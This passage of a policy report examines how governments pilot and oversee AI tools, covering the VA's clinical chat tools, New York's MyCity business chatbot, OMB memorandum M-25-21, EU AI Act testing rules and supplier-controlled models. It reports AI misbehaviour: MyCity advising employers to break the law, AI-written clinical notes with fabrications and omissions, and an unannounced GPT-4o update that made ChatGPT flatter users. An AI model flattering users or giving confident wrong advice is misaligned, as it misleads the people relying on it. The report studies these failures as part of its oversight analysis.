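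The ministry is also developing a chatbot for people in disputes over child arrangements. The Justice AI Unit, the ministry's AI team, says it has trained the chatbot on GOV.UK content and can test it at scale with AI personas that simulate users. Simulated patients were a poor guide to real people in the Oxford experiment, so the ministry should also test the chatbot with volunteers. A parent who has just separated may leave out a fact that would change the advice, such as a history of violence.

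### Old systems and lessons from pilots

An AI tool can only work with the records it receives. If Core Case Data failed to display a medical report in a benefit appeal, the tool would still write a fluent summary of the remaining documents. The judge might have even less reason to suspect that something was missing.

The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) warned that poor data and outdated technology were putting AI adoption at risk. The government estimated that 28 per cent of central government systems were "legacy" in 2024, for example because the supplier no longer supported them. Of the 72 highest-risk systems, 21 still had no funding for repairs. After working with the National Archives to prepare legislation and case law for use by AI, the Government Digital Service (GDS) advised public bodies to sort out their data, governance and skills before investing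 in AI (Horton, 2026, *GDS and National Archives pilot highlights importance of data maturity*).

The committee also found that the government had no systematic way to collect and share lessons from AI pilots. In the NAO survey it relied on, 70 per cent of public bodies were piloting or planning to use AI.

*What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026), by the Government Digital Service (GDS), draws lessons from a set of "test-and-learn" projects that includes Justice Transcribe. It reports that departments ran pilots successfully and that AI tools had summarised over 150,000 probation meetings. But expanding beyond a pilot was slow, teams in different departments repeated each other's work, and many struggled to show early on that a tool was worth having. GDS therefore plans to concentrate on a smaller number of large projects.

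That should reduce duplication, but it also moves the government towards the kind of programme where the NAO found most of agile's failures. GDS gave no example of a pilot that a department had stopped because the tool made too many mistakes. Some experiments in a large set ought to fail, and the NAO advises public bodies in its guide to expect this. The departments may have chosen only safe projects, or they may not have publicised the failures.

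The guide also warns of pilots "drifting into live use without proper controls". It suggests that audit committees ask how a public body will decide whether to stop, expand or redesign a pilot, and how it will measure success. A body that answered both questions before starting the pilot would have exit criteria. However, the guide is not binding, so a department can go ahead without a good answer.

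### Clinical notes that nobody can trace

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives staff two general-purpose AI chat tools, its own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and allows them to use patient information in both. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that VA had no way to measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical work. As a partial indication, the inspectors looked at an application in which staff shared their prompts. Of the 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, mostly for writing notes about patients.

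One study cited in the review found that AI-written clinical notes had a fabrication rate of 1.5 per cent, and that 44 per cent of the fabrications could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5 per cent of the relevant sentences, and 17 per cent of those omissions were similarly serious. Serious omissions were roughly as common as serious fabrications. The omissions are probably harder to catch, because a doctor can question a strange sentence but has to remember what is missing.

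VA already treated Ambient AI Scribe, a more specialised tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, as "high-impact", and required tests before deployment, monitoring and human oversight. It required none of these for the chat tools, although staff were using them for much the same job. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because chat tools write new text that may end up in a patient's record, rather than finding existing pages.

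VA's patient safety system receives about 180,000 reports a year of errors and near misses. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. This is very weak evidence that the tools were safe, because the reporting form had no category for AI. If a chat tool dropped an allergy from a summary and the patient then received the wrong drug, staff might report a medication error without knowing that AI had contributed. VA also did not label notes written with AI, so it could not go back and check them.

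The National Center for Patient Safety, the part of VA that studies such reports, had asked in 2025 for staff to be able to select AI as a cause. Another department, which shares the system, had not made a formal decision. The centre's AI lead told the inspectors that VA's AI leaders had not involved the centre when they introduced the chat tools.

The inspectors did not review patients' records, so they could assess VA's ability to detect harm but not how much harm occurred. Their January 2026 warning, published before the final report, led VA to add a patient safety representative to one of its AI committees and plan an AI category for the reporting form. VA also promised rules for clinical use, tests and continued monitoring, with a target of April 2027, a year and a half after the review began. It should be able to label AI-written notes sooner than that.

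Copilot Chat could not search the web when the inspectors examined it, but VA had enabled web search by the time they published their findings. An assessment of the earlier version would not have covered errors from unreliable websites.

The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents. Colleagues had evaluated their prompts, and the team checked the output against the original material. VA's clinicians had no comparable set of centrally tested prompts.

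### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023 to answer questions from business owners. In March 2024, journalists at The Markup and THE CITY reported that it was advising businesses to break the law, such as by telling employers they could take a share of workers' tips. The city left the chatbot online. NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* quoted the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich, who called this "reckless and irresponsible".

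Officials had known that a wrong answer could be damaging. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes a panel discussion in which Kevin Kim, the city's small business commissioner, mentioned an Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a customer about refunds. "That can't happen to government," he said. A partner in the firm that worked on the tool with Kim's office recalled that the question in every meeting was "How do we get to yes?" He said concerns were something to work through, not a reason to slow down.

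The journalists found the errors by asking questions whose answers they could check. The city could have done the same before launch with a few hundred questions and answers approved by its lawyers. An employer who received a clear but wrong answer had no reason to complain, and workers who lost their tips might never have learned that the advice came from a city website.

Then-mayor Eric Adams defended the chatbot by saying that improvements would make it the best of its kind, according to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York’s functionally unusable business chatbot*. Early versions of software often improve, but the city could have taken the chatbot offline while it fixed the legal answers. Business owners could still have consulted the laws and official guidance.

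Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in late January 2026 that he would shut the chatbot down, about 22 months after the journalists exposed it. He called it "functionally unusable", put its cost at around half a million dollars, and cited it as an example of the waste behind the city's $12 billion budget gap. *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (The Markup, 2026) reported that officials had not yet set a date for removing it. Adams had kept the service running despite its wrong legal advice, and the city decided to end it only after an election and a budget dispute.

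The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the city had managed the wider MyCity programme poorly, at a cost of $100 million. City & State reported in *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) that by July Mamdani's government had started to adopt AI, and that he faced calls both to expand and to restrict its use.

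### When US agencies may skip the tests

American federal agencies, unlike New York City, must follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memorandum encourages agencies to adopt AI quickly but sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. It presumes a use is high-impact if AI is a principal basis for deciding who gets or keeps a benefit, or who may have committed benefit fraud.

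Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on people's rights, and compares it with the existing process. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train staff, provide human oversight and, when appropriate, offer people a timely human review and an appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the AI.

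A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it meets four conditions. It must be limited in scale and duration, and the agency's chief AI officer must approve it and keep it on a central list. People must be able to choose whether to take part "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed decision. The agency must also apply the usual safeguards "where practicable".

One argument for the exemption is that requiring a full impact assessment for a two-week trial with twenty volunteers could discourage agencies from running small trials at all. But the memorandum does not specify how many people or months count as "limited", and HMCTS left the same word undefined in its criteria for Common Platform. An agency could call a large early release a pilot and expose thousands of claimants to a system before completing the required tests. A limit on the number of people and an end date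 would make that harder.

Agencies can also avoid the safeguards by arguing that AI is not a "principal basis" for a decision. A caseworker who rejects a claim after reading an AI summary has made the decision, but may have taken all the facts from the summary. The VA inspectors used this exception for their own work with Copilot and checked its output against the sources. A caseworker with forty files to finish may skip that check.

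### Consent under the EU AI Act

The European Union is stricter about testing AI on the public. Its 2024 AI Act treats AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for benefits, or if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law. The Act makes exceptions for narrow tasks, so simple transcription may fall outside these rules.

Article 60 allows a provider to test a high-risk system on real people before its release. The provider must submit a plan to the national regulator and obtain approval, though no reply within 30 days generally counts as approval. A test may last up to six months and may be extended once, by up to six more. The provider must protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations.

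Under Article 61, participants must give informed consent before the test. The provider must explain the test's purpose, how long it will last, how to refuse or withdraw, and how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering a disadvantage. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement where asking for consent would make the test impossible. These rules meet several of van de Poel's conditions and add individual consent, which he left out.

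Some people may still not consent freely. Someone waiting for money to pay the rent could fear that refusing will annoy the benefits office, despite the form's assurances. Those who agree may also be more confident with computers than those who decline, so a successful test could be weak evidence about the people most likely to struggle. Where appeals take as long as they do in Britain, a six-month test could end before a tribunal has examined the first disputed decisions.

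The EU AI Act's articles on testing have applied since 2 August 2026. The main duties for high-risk uses such as benefits were due to apply from the same date, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. They include the duty to tell people that such a system is helping to make decisions about them. The Act does not protect claimants in Britain.

### What a benefit claimant could do

Suppose an agency uses AI to summarise disability benefit claims, and one summary leaves out a specialist's letter. The claimant's options depend on the country and on whether the agency is running a trial or a full service.

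| Can the claimant... | US federal service | US federal pilot | EU real-world test | British service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| know that AI is involved? | From a public list of AI uses | By notice, when possible | Yes, before the test | From a public record, if one exists |
| refuse? | No general right | When possible | Yes, at any time | No general right |
| complain? | Feedback route, where appropriate | Where practicable | To the provider or regulator | Through ordinary complaints |
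| have the decision reopened? | Human review and appeal, when appropriate | Where practicable | Can ask to have the AI's output reversed or disregarded | Through ordinary reconsideration and appeal |

The table covers the case where the American agency classifies the use as high-impact. Otherwise, the claimant has only whatever appeal rights already existed.

British claimants can challenge a benefit decision whether or not AI played a part, but this protects them only if they suspect that something went wrong. Central government departments must publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in making decisions. According to the Public Accounts Committee, only 33 such records from the whole public sector were online in January 2025, though officials expected the number to rise. Even a complete set would not tell claimants whether one of these tools had summarised their files.

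Officials also told the committee that new data legislation would let people challenge automated decisions. The legislation, passed in 2025, mainly protects people affected by decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If a caseworker reads an AI summary and then decides, that will usually count as meaningful involvement, even if the summary left out the letter.

The decision letter could state that AI summarised the evidence, list the documents it read and give a deadline for reporting any that are missing. This simple addition would help more than another public register, because the claimant knows about the specialist's letter and has good reason to check that it is listed.

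The American and European rules also share a gap. Both give people a choice mainly while a system is officially on trial, but under iterative deployment the system keeps changing after it goes live. A claimant who had the right to refuse the first version may therefore have no right to refuse a later, untested one.

### A model that the supplier controls

HMCTS could fix Core Case Data because it controlled the software, but an agency that buys access to a frontier model usually cannot inspect or alter the model. OMB therefore allows such agencies to test the model from outside, for example by sending it questions and checking the answers, or by giving the supplier test material and getting the results back. The first method is better because the supplier does not evaluate its own model.

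A language model also needs more repeated testing than ordinary software, because it can answer the same question differently each time. If a model leaves a document out of its summary in one run out of ten, a single test has a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem, and ten tests have about a 65 per cent chance of catching it. Its mistakes are also easy to overlook, because a summary that omits a document can be as well written as a complete one.

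Suppliers can also change a model after the agency has tested it. OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter ChatGPT users, and did not announce it. A supplier may also retire an old version, leaving the agency to accept the new one or find a replacement. M-25-21 requires a new assessment after a significant modification, but the agency has to know about the modification. This is harder when AI is built into office software, since users may not always notice it, as the NAO's guide points out.

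An agency could keep 200 old case files for which experienced staff had listed the important evidence. Before switching to a new version, it would run the files through both versions and compare the results. If the new version omitted important evidence from 2 per cent of files, the agency would have a 98 per cent chance of seeing at least one such omission. The contract would need to guarantee advance notice of changes and enough time to run the comparison.

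Once the tool is in use, the supplier, the agency and the claimant may each see only part of a fault. The supplier may see patterns in requests and technical failures across many customers, subject to its privacy terms, but it does not know what evidence a particular file should contain. The agency can check the file but may see only its own few errors. The claimant may know what is missing but never see the summary. Someone has to combine this information, so the contract should require the supplier to tell the agency about relevant faults reported by other customers.

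The agency should decide whether to stop using the tool, and it can stop sending cases to the tool without the supplier's permission. But it then needs staff who can still read the files without AI. If managers have already cut those posts to achieve the promised savings, claims will pile up as soon as the tool is turned off. Returning to an earlier version depends on the supplier, because the agency cannot restore a model that the supplier no longer runs.

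Correcting an error means fixing the tool and reopening the decisions it affected. Only the supplier can retrain the model, but the agency can change the model's instructions, add checks or restrict what it does. Reopening decisions is up to the agency, which needs a record of which cases used the tool, which version it used, which documents the tool received and what it wrote. HMCTS had such records when it traced Common Platform's failed notifications, but VA had none for its AI-written notes.

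Agencies have the most power to obtain these terms before they sign. The Federation of American Scientists found that US agencies and suppliers can struggle to work out when in a purchase to do risk and impact assessments. An agency that does the assessment after signing may find that it needs version records or notice of changes and have to pay extra for them. The Public Accounts Committee heard that a few large companies dominate the AI market and that public bodies risk being locked in to one supplier, which would weaken their position further. A single tribunal has little influence over a company with a billion users, but a national government buying for all its courts, hospitals and benefits offices could make these terms a condition of purchase.
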